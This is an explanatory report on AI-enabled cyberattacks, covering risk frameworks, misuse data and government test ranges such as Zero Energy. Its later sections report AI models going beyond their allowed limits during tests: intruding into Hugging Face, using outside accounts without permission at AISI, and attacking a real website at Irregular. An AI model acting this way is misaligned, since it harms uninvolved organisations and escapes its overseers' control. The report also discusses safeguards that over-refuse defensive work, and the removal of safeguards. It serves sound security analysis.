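# Where to intervene against AI-enabled cyberattacks: limiting capabilities, strengthening defences and containing damage

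## A cyber-capable model as a hazard, and three places to act

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter a computer system without permission, to steal or alter its data, or to stop it working. Attackers include criminals after money, foreign intelligence services, political activists and disgruntled employees. Skilled humans used to do nearly all of the technical work. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software can now do much of it, and much of the defenders' work too. People can therefore reduce the harm from attacks by limiting the models' capabilities, strengthening the systems that attackers target, or containing the damage after a break-in.

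### How an attack unfolds

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes four stages that most attacks have in common. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about a target and looks for weaknesses. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, for instance by sending an email with a harmful attachment. The breach occurs when the attacker gains unauthorised access. In the last stage, called "affect", the attacker carries out the purpose of the break-in, such as copying documents, redirecting payments or shutting a system down. A persistent attacker may repeat these stages several times, because controlling one machine makes it easier to survey the next. Defenders can stop an attack at any stage.

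Some attackers choose a victim and prepare for months, while others attack whatever they can reach. The NCSC advises every organisation connected to the internet to assume that it will be a victim of these indiscriminate attacks.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use to get in. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the systems that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, extends the idea to flaws in hardware and firmware.

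When NCSC wrote, zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and mostly better-resourced attackers used them. Their advantage seldom lasted. Once a zero-day becomes public, other people build reusable attacks on it, sometimes within days, and anyone with modest skill can then try them at little cost on every unpatched machine.

### Why the same skill serves both sides

Fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both start with reading the code, noticing the mistake and working out what triggers it. A capability that serves both harmful and beneficial ends is called dual-use, and security had many dual-use tools before AI. For example, penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems, use software that scans for known vulnerabilities, and the NCSC noted that attackers use it too.

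In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point where the two jobs eventually diverge. Their benchmark splits each of 430 tasks, all built on known vulnerabilities, into three steps. Security analysis explains what is wrong. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. An exploit uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. For one 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language common on websites, the analysis describes faulty error handling, the proof of concept crashes the program, and a public exploit gives remote control of the server. A maintainer has an obvious use for the explanation and the crash, but hardly ever needs the exploit.

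The middle step is difficult because some proofs of concept leave an attacker most of the work, while others are close to a working exploit. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade each one on a four-level scale according to how much work remained, then checked the grades by giving validated proofs of concept to two AI models and asking for exploits. With proofs of concept at the most dangerous grade, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks and the other's from 21 to 26. On nine tasks at the lowest grade, neither model produced an exploit. The scale therefore tracks a real difference. But even with detailed guidelines and no deadline set by an attacker, the experts gave identical grades in only 52.5% of paired comparisons, and in more than one pair in six they disagreed about whether the request was safe or risky.

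An AI developer has to draw that line automatically, for every user. The test included seven closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Five of them refused every request above the risk threshold, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem after an intrusion in July 2026. Its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blames guardrails that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that policy restrictions broad enough to hinder attackers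 can also slow the spread of defensive tools and so weaken security.

Offensive skill can come from general improvements in a model, so a developer cannot simply leave it out. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, announced that its then unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company also said it was joining with large technology companies to secure critical software. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities.

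Dual use is a concern in biology too, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives three reasons why AI is likely to disrupt cybersecurity in particular. First, coding ability is commercially valuable, so developers will keep improving it whatever happens in security. Second, a cyberattack needs a laptop, whereas a biological weapon needs a laboratory and a radiological one needs radioactive material, which governments can regulate. Third, the need for skilled human labour used to limit the number of attacks, and that limit loosens when software can do the work. The second reason matters most for choosing where to intervene, because it means governments cannot limit cyberattacks by licensing suppliers of dangerous materials, as they can with other weapons.

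### Hazard, event, consequence

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out how a model with such skills could lead to large-scale harm. Ze Shen Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, takes his vocabulary from international standards for risk management. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that comes from a standard for medical devices. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. A consequence is the outcome of an event, as it affects what people are trying to achieve. For cyber offence he fills in the terms as follows:

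- the hazard is a model with offensive cyber capabilities;
- the event is a cyberattack;
- the consequences include compromised critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and more international conflict.

In safety engineering, a hazard is something that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. A tank of fuel is a hazard even when nothing is burning. A capable model is a hazard in the same sense, even if it is only ever used to repair software. Harm requires a further step, which in this pathway is a malicious person getting hold of the model and using it. Chin gives two reasons for calling the capability a hazard. It is dual-use, so it may or may not lead to harm, and AI developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, which resembles hazard analysis in safety engineering.

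Chin concedes that separating hazards from other sources of risk is partly subjective. NCSC, for example, defines risk in cybersecurity as the potential for a threat (a person or thing likely to cause damage) to exploit a vulnerability with some harmful result. Under that definition, the risk starts with an attacker and a weak system, and the attacker's choice of tools is a detail. Both descriptions can be true of the same attack, but Chin's directs attention first to the AI developer, and NCSC's to whoever runs the system.

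He derives three places for measures from the pathway. Upstream, developers can reduce what the models are able to do. Downstream, organisations can strengthen their cyber defences, and further downstream they can limit the damage that a successful attack causes. More broadly, upstream measures also include decisions about whether to release a model and who may use it for what. Stronger defences make an attack less likely to succeed, whatever model the attacker has.

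Chin also compares cyber offence with biological and chemical weapons. A cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital domain, in theory without human involvement. Its path to harm is less direct, because the harm depends on the target. The same method of entry might make a shop lose a day's trade and a hospital lose its patient records. Limiting the damage can therefore help even where no one can control the attacker's skill.

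He cites Stuxnet as a precedent. It was a worm built to attack industrial control systems and is often described as the first weapon of cyber warfare. In 2010 it reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, forcing Iran to decommission them, and it may have set back the country's nuclear programme. Stuxnet is good evidence that code can break machinery, the link in the pathway that a sceptic might doubt most. But because modern AI was probably not involved, it doesn't show how much a capable model adds to an attacker's chances.

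Chin assigns no probabilities or severities to his risks, and lists this among the paper's limitations. His pathway can therefore show where a measure would act but not how much it would achieve. Later work has begun to supply numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models of cyber risk and uses estimates from human and simulated experts to connect AI test scores to the factors in each model. It needs these factors because expected harm depends on how many people attack, how often, with what success and at what cost.

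### How well the classification fits

Alongside the pathway, Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions. Cyber offence comes out like this:

- *Intent*: intentional, a matter of misuse and not of accident.
- *Competency*: competent. The danger comes from a model that succeeds at something, and not from one that fails.
- *Entity*: variable. Humans, AI systems or a combination may carry out the attack.
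- *Polarity*: single-agent, so that the cause does not lie in the interaction of several parties.
- *Linearity*: linear, with harm following step by step and without feedback loops or cascades.
- *Reach*: internalised, meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the chain of activity.
- *Order*: first-order, meaning that the harm is not a side effect of some earlier harm.

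The labels matter because Chin attaches measures to them, so a wrong label would leave out useful measures. He recommends traditional risk management for linear risks, and techniques that examine a whole system and its internal dependencies for non-linear ones. He proposes nothing extra for internalised risks, but for risks that spill over onto third parties he recommends impact assessments and rules that make people bear the costs they impose on others.

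The label "linear" suits an attack in which someone picks one company, breaks in and steals its files, but it fits attacks on shared software badly. NCSC's 2016 list of attack methods included subverting the supply chain, so that the victim receives equipment or software already tampered with. When thousands of organisations rely on the same product, one compromise can reach many that the attacker never thought about, and their failures can interrupt the work of others that do not use the product. Chin labels cyber offence "linear" and lists disrupted supply chains among its consequences, yet his example of a non-linear risk is a small disruption that cascades through a tightly optimised global supply chain.

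"Internalised" has a similar difficulty. One can stretch "directly involved" to cover the organisation under attack, but hardly to cover the patients of a hospital whose software supplier was the target. Cyberattacks also involve externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A vendor that ships careless code and a customer that never installs the patch both save money, while other people bear part of the loss. "First-order" also seems not to fit, since a conflict between states that grows out of an attack on a power grid looks like a clear second-order effect.

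Even the label "intentional" fits less well than it did when Chin wrote. The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a combination of models that OpenAI was testing for cyber skill. According to OpenAI (2026), they broke into Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of a narrow test goal. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and no person meant to attack it. It would be strange to call the episode misuse, but "accident" hardly describes a series of purposeful steps. Chin allowed for attacks by AI systems acting alone by marking the entity as variable, but his label for intent still assumes a culprit.

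None of this invalidates the pathway. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each pathway covers a single scenario, and most of his labels are accurate for a targeted attack by a human criminal. But they are a poor guide to attacks that spread, which are likely to include some of the most costly.

### A longer chain, and a missing place to act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more detailed chain with five steps. Someone develops an AI capability; it diffuses, becoming available to various users; someone uses it in a way that could cause harm; an initial harm follows; and that harm leads to a wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff (use), gains access to confidential files (initial harm), and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them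 to copy a weapon or learn its weak points (impact).

Measures at the first two steps modify capabilities. For example, a developer might decline to build a certain ability, or might release a model in stages to a growing circle of users. Measures at later steps are adaptation, which reduces the expected harm while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. Adaptive measures can avoid, defend against or remedy harm. Avoiding means making harmful use harder or less attractive, defending means keeping a harmful use from achieving its initial harm, and remedying means reducing the impact once that harm has occurred.

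They apply the scheme to terrorists who use AI against critical infrastructure. Avoidance includes international agreements that help states track and prosecute attackers. Defence includes AI tools that find and patch vulnerabilities, and networks for sharing warnings between organisations. Remedy includes backup power for hospitals, compensation schemes and drills for restarting a power grid.

The two schemes line up as follows.

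| Step, in Bernardi and colleagues | Their measure | Nearest point in Chin's pathway | His measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Change what developers build | Hazard: a capable model exists | Reduce capability |
| Diffusion | Change who gets access | Hazard: the developer deploys it | No separate measure |
| Use | Avoid | A malicious actor takes up the model | No separate measure |
| Initial harm | Defend | Event: an attack | Boost defences |
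| Impact | Remedy | Consequence | Limit damage |

The two frameworks match only roughly on the attack itself. Chin's event is any attack that someone carries out, whether or not it works. Bernardi and colleagues count the attempt as part of use and its first success as the initial harm. Their division is more helpful for judging defences, because a good defence leaves the number of attempts unchanged and lowers the number that succeed.

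The larger difference is the row for avoidance. A model leads to an attack only if someone decides to attack, and none of Chin's three places is for changing that decision. Elsewhere in the paper he does list measures against intentional risks, such as checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use, but most of these depend on the company that supplies the model. Avoidance in the other scheme works on attackers whatever model they have. It can mean threatening them with punishment or denying them something they need, as when a company makes its employees' contact details harder to find. NCSC tells organisations that they have no control over attackers' capabilities and motivations, and can only reduce their own vulnerabilities. That is sound advice for a single firm, but a government can prosecute attackers.

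Bernardi and colleagues chose terrorists for their example partly because small non-state groups may fear retaliation less than states do. For the same reason, deterrence through the threat of punishment will work least well on them. The border between avoidance and defence is unclear. Their example lists intrusion detection under avoidance, though most security teams would call it defence.

Bernardi and colleagues built the framework to support their argument that upstream measures can be expected to weaken as developers multiply. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, another company was offering to match it for a tenth of the estimated cost. So each year more organisations can reach any fixed level of capability. A rule tied to that level has to cover smaller and smaller developers,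 perhaps one day individuals, and supervising them all would be impractical and, in the view of Bernardi and colleagues, undesirable. Some developers will release models without safeguards because safeguards can make a product worse, and some countries will let them. People who obtain a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and thieves may steal parameters that developers never meant to release.

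This argument applies to limits set at an absolute level of capability. Bernardi and colleagues accept that limits on the most advanced models of the day may remain workable, because few organisations are ever at the frontier. They also recommend releasing frontier models in stages and giving defenders access while generally available models are still weaker. Upstream measures like this give defenders more time, and their value depends on how many flaws people fix before that time runs out.

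Chin reaches a similar view through a different argument. A legal and economic principle holds that the duty to prevent harm should rest with whoever can do so most cheaply, and he accepts that for AI this points towards developers. He nonetheless calls an upstream focus "a necessary but insufficient condition" for managing risk well, and also wants measures at the level of applications and society. It is easy to accept that an upstream focus is insufficient, but "necessary" is harder to apply to models that have already spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers who run capable open-weight models can work offline, beyond anyone's oversight. It is too late to withhold the capabilities of those models, which leaves deterrence, defence and damage limitation.

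## How AI enables attacks: reported cases and controlled tests

Security researchers use the word "uplift" for the increase in an attacker's success, speed, volume or reach from using AI. A model can supply a skill the attacker lacks, or finish in minutes a task that would take a person days. It can let one attacker try hundreds of targets instead of a few. It can also carry an attack from one stage to the next without waiting for instructions, and people usually call such attacks autonomous.

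Evidence of how much AI helps attackers comes from real attacks and controlled tests. AI companies, security firms and government agencies publish what they learn about real attacks, but each sees only part of what attackers do. In tests, models attack simulated networks and testers can record every step, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real network hard or easy to attack. The two kinds of evidence seemed to differ in late 2026. Agencies said that attackers were using familiar methods more quickly and cheaply, while models in tests found new routes through a network that specialists had tried to secure.

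### Supplying missing skill

*What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Users of 560 accounts (67%) used AI to help prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware (harmful software). Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", which means moving between machines in a network after breaking in.

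Over the year, use shifted towards these later steps. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, sending deceptive messages to gain entry, fell by 8.6%. Work inside a network used to require technical knowledge, but Anthropic found that people without much of it were now getting the model to do the work. The least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Security teams have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker, but a difference of four is too small to tell the two groups apart. A better sign was whether a user had built software around the model that let it link the stages of an attack with little human input.

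Anthropic also scored each user for risk, rating 33% as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. This rise is harder to interpret because the company chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans, selecting those it knew enough about to analyse the users' techniques. Someone who spends weeks using a model inside a network probably leaves more to analyse than someone who asks for one phishing email. Better detection or a more capable Claude could also explain part of the change. Anthropic could not observe people who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model themselves. Even for its own users, it often can't tell from a record of requests and answers whether the attack worked.

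Google's analysts similarly reported in September that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). However, a small group that can attack as many organisations as an intelligence service may still lack the skill to get into the well-defended ones.

### Speed and volume

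The clearest evidence about speed comes from the NCSC's account of "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a model to hacking tools and lets it select which to run next. Developers wrote these frameworks for authorised security testing, and criminals then adopted them. The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the frameworks work faster than human attackers who lack such tools, search more exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run on a large scale.

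The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. But it explained that speed still matters, because an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs that "might once have gone unnoticed for years". Many organisations with poor security had in effect been relying on attackers not having time to look.

ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security, drew more attention than any other framework in the autumn. Its developers released it in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. The code-hosting site GitHub removed it on 8 October, with little apparent effect. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet scans up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate testers also run the tool, so the number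 of installations can't be taken as the number of attackers. The increase does show how quickly a free tool can spread once people have copies.

The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations by a group it calls Vapor Panda. Someone reportedly used the same tool to break into systems at the European Commission that month. Nobody has published how many of these organisations the group broke into, which would be a much better measure of harm than the number it targeted.

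### Autonomy across stages

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier. A group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Some of the model's reported successes were false, such as invented login details or public information presented as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

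ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, writes that nation-state actors can now "automate up to 90% of intrusions". That could mean nine out of ten attacks or nine-tenths of the labour in each attack. Anthropic was estimating the share of labour, which is also a poor measure of how independently the AI acted. People still chose the victims and made the main decisions, which take little time but determine what the attack is for. Anthropic could observe this campaign in detail because the attackers were using its own model. It could not have observed a group running an open-weight model in the same way.

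A year later, such systems had become more common. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. It covers misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, which the company can examine directly, and of other companies' tools, where it has to rely on the traces attackers leave behind. Google also has a commercial interest in these findings. Its short post about them, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a Google product that defends against such attacks. The shift Google describes may well be real, but the post's title goes beyond the public evidence.

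The FBI has used similar language, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. According to ThreatRoundup, the tools in the attacks the FBI described automate the work from the first survey of a target to the theft of data, while people pick the targets and supervise. "Autonomous" therefore describes how the attack runs once someone has started it. No agency has reported a criminal AI system that chooses its own victims and aims.

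### What the official counts measure

Most official statements from late 2026 give no numbers. The FBI's public warning of 5 December said that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. (The warning uses "SI-enabled" because an executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI.) The bureau identified no targeted agencies or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, however, has reported five confirmed attacks involving AI agents.

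The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes annual figures, and its April 2026 report was the first to include a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the totals for 2025: 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all cybercrime. Most of the AI-related losses came from fraud, including $632 million from investment scams. A scammer can fake a video of a financial adviser without breaking into a computer system. These figures are therefore of little use for judging the hazard in this pathway, which is a model that can find and exploit flaws in software.

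The figures are probably too low even for fraud, because the FBI thinks many victims do not realise that AI played a part, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims of break-ins may not realise it either. An organisation that finds an intruder in its network can sometimes infer from the pace of the commands that software was issuing them, but if the attacker used AI only to write the malware, there may be no sign of it.

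The NCSC has a wider view than any single company. According to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified part, and "a marked rise" is hard to assess without a number. Two of the agency's messages in November also appear to conflict. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software makers were then fixing vulnerabilities in record numbers, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September.

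Both statements can be true. The first compares newly found vulnerabilities with how often attackers exploit them, while the second concerns attacks in which someone used AI, whatever weakness they exploited. Some of those attackers may have been breaking into networks for years and then switched to AI tools, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole. Reports of AI use are not enough to distinguish additional attacks from those that would have happened without AI. That would take a count of all successful break-ins over time, including those that victims never report.

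Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, told CyberScoop and a conference audience in September that states and criminals were using AI at an exponentially increasing rate. "I don't think we've hit the crest yet," he said.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

Tests avoid the problem of unseen attacks because the tester decides what happens. Early tests used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found these puzzles inadequate. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that they lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defensive monitoring. AISI started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic connections and some defensive software.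 A model has to plan an attack on the range, link many steps and recover when one fails.

"The Last Ones" is a range of this kind that simulates a small, weakly defended company network, through which AISI deliberately left a route. A full attack has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

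*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system and that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones, since chance could easily produce the difference. The step counts are more informative because they measure partial progress.

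AISI concluded from the first result only that the model could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own "where access to a network has been gained". It added that its test ranges differ from real networks and may be easier to attack.

### Zero Energy

AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder simulation, Zero Energy. It models the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and follows many standard defensive practices. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route deliberately built in for the attacker, so a model has to find one that its builders did not know about.

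AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The headline figure of five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

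The models got through by treating the network as a research problem, forming and testing hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools when the existing ones were not enough. AISI was most struck by this approach, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It had also expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency had said only a week earlier that real attackers were exploiting nothing new.

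Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that the model has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were only 78%, a run of twelve successes would still happen about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably higher. But repeating the test on the same network doesn't show how the model would do on a different one. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions, so the gap between the models may be smaller than these results suggest.

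The conditions of the test limit what anyone can conclude about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of them:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore measures what the models can do and not what an ordinary customer can get from them.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people watching and responding. A median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice and act.
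- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger one offers more ways in, but also more to search through.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they in effect started with a foothold inside the network.
- The models had no internet access, so they could not download tools as a human attacker would.

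At least one of these conditions, the lack of internet access, made the test harder, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' technical ability. It is less clear for real attacks, because nobody knows how many of the 12 runs a competent defender would have stopped.

The accidental foothold matters most for comparisons with real break-ins. The Last Ones also tested what a model can do after someone has gained access, so neither range provides much evidence about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy. Until then, the best public evidence on this comes from the consulting firm Booz Allen, which compared 18 models on a simulated network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos took administrator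 control on every attempt when given a stolen employee's login. It also broke in from outside without a login and took over the network. The other 17 models failed this harder test.

Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 15th of the 18, but the order no longer held when the testers paired it with inexpensive attack software. Anthropic similarly found that, among the users it had banned, the software around the model was a better sign of danger than the number of techniques they used. Testing a model on its own can therefore underestimate what an attacker with good software could do with it.

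### Real software, but no defended network

Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber skills, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests. In FrontierCyber, a model must achieve a security goal against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench contains multi-stage attacks. The Atomic Challenges are shorter tasks that each focus on one skill.

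| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

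The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and they do not match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The results therefore do not show that models have mastered each level in order and have only Elite left to solve. The overall improvement is still clear, but both models failed every Elite challenge.

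FrontierCyber addresses the objection that cyber ranges, as artificial networks, may contain artificial mistakes. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in products that people use. One was in a widely deployed database system and allowed an attacker who could reach the server to run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that isolates such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to those responsible for the products.

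Attacking a single product is much simpler than attacking an organisation, where the attacker also has to find out where the product is running, reach it, move on to something valuable and avoid discovery. The evasion row shows that success at staying hidden hardly changed between the two models, while nearly everything else improved. This fits the NCSC's description of real attacks, in which it found current frameworks "noisy" and easy to detect. Zero Energy tested stealth least of all, because there were no defenders to detect the attack.

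Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but the same model beat AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, every time. "Hardened" covers a wide range. Zero Energy followed many good practices, but it had no defenders on duty and the models began with a foothold. The results are compatible if GPT-6 Astra can defeat a well-configured network that nobody is watching but still fails against the most heavily protected products. Constantin reports that AISI nonetheless said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold, the company's highest for cyber capability.

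### Harm without a malicious user

The tests have caused real break-ins, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the intrusion did not involve Astra, the then-unreleased model that later solved Zero Energy.

Two smaller cases came to light within weeks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted outside the agreed limits during tests at AISI and Irregular. AISI had given the models it was testing internet access to fetch tools and told them which simulated networks to attack, but it had not told them clearly how they could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, for example by using outside accounts and services without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and models from another laboratory for the rest. The test began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers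 on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

At Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. The model, which had been told it had no internet access, attacked the real website as if it were part of the exercise. It exploited a basic vulnerability and used login details it found there. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, and OpenAI stresses that the model did not need a zero-day or a sophisticated escape from the test environment.

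Nobody in these cases wanted to harm the organisations affected. The cases combined a model with offensive skill, an instruction to attack something, and a mistake about which systems were part of the target. The harm at Irregular was small, but the case shows that an attack can begin with a tester's error as well as a criminal's decision. The website was poorly protected, so the attack did not require an exceptional model.

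### Why the tests run ahead of the attacks

The sceptical reading is that AI has so far done little more than make familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The agencies with the best view of real attacks support this. Horne said that the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", and the FBI and CISA also say the techniques are the same as before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. The NCSC adds that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

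This is the best available description of attacks up to November 2026, but models may be capable of more. Attackers have little reason to invent new methods while old ones work. If a company has left an administrator page open to the internet, for example, a criminal can use it without a model capable of original research. The absence of new methods may therefore be due more to victims' weak security than to limits in the attackers' tools.

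The attackers in these cases also used different systems from those in the strongest tests. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the autumn's attacks largely to frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards on, only in mid-November, after most of the period in which the NCSC observed the rise. Zero Energy is therefore a poor guide to what those attackers could do. The Last Ones, with its weak defences and planted route, probably resembles their victims' networks more closely, and several models could already solve it in the spring.

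The record also depends on what defenders notice. Security teams catch noisy attacks more often than quiet ones, and they can attribute an attack to AI only when the AI leaves recognisable traces. If someone used a model to find a zero-day and then exploited it by hand, the attack would look to the victim like the work of a skilled human. Such cases may be rare or non-existent, but their absence from reports on agentic frameworks is weak evidence either way, because those reports cover tools that do leave recognisable traces.

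The tests leave out much of what an attacker has to do. A model on a test range does not have to choose a worthwhile victim, turn stolen data into money or keep its access while people try to remove it. AISI did not measure whether the Astra models could avoid detection or cause lasting damage on a live network. The tests show that a model can carry out the core technical steps of an attack on a secured network without human help, but not that attackers have done this to a defended organisation. No public report from 2026 describes such a case clearly enough to show that they have.

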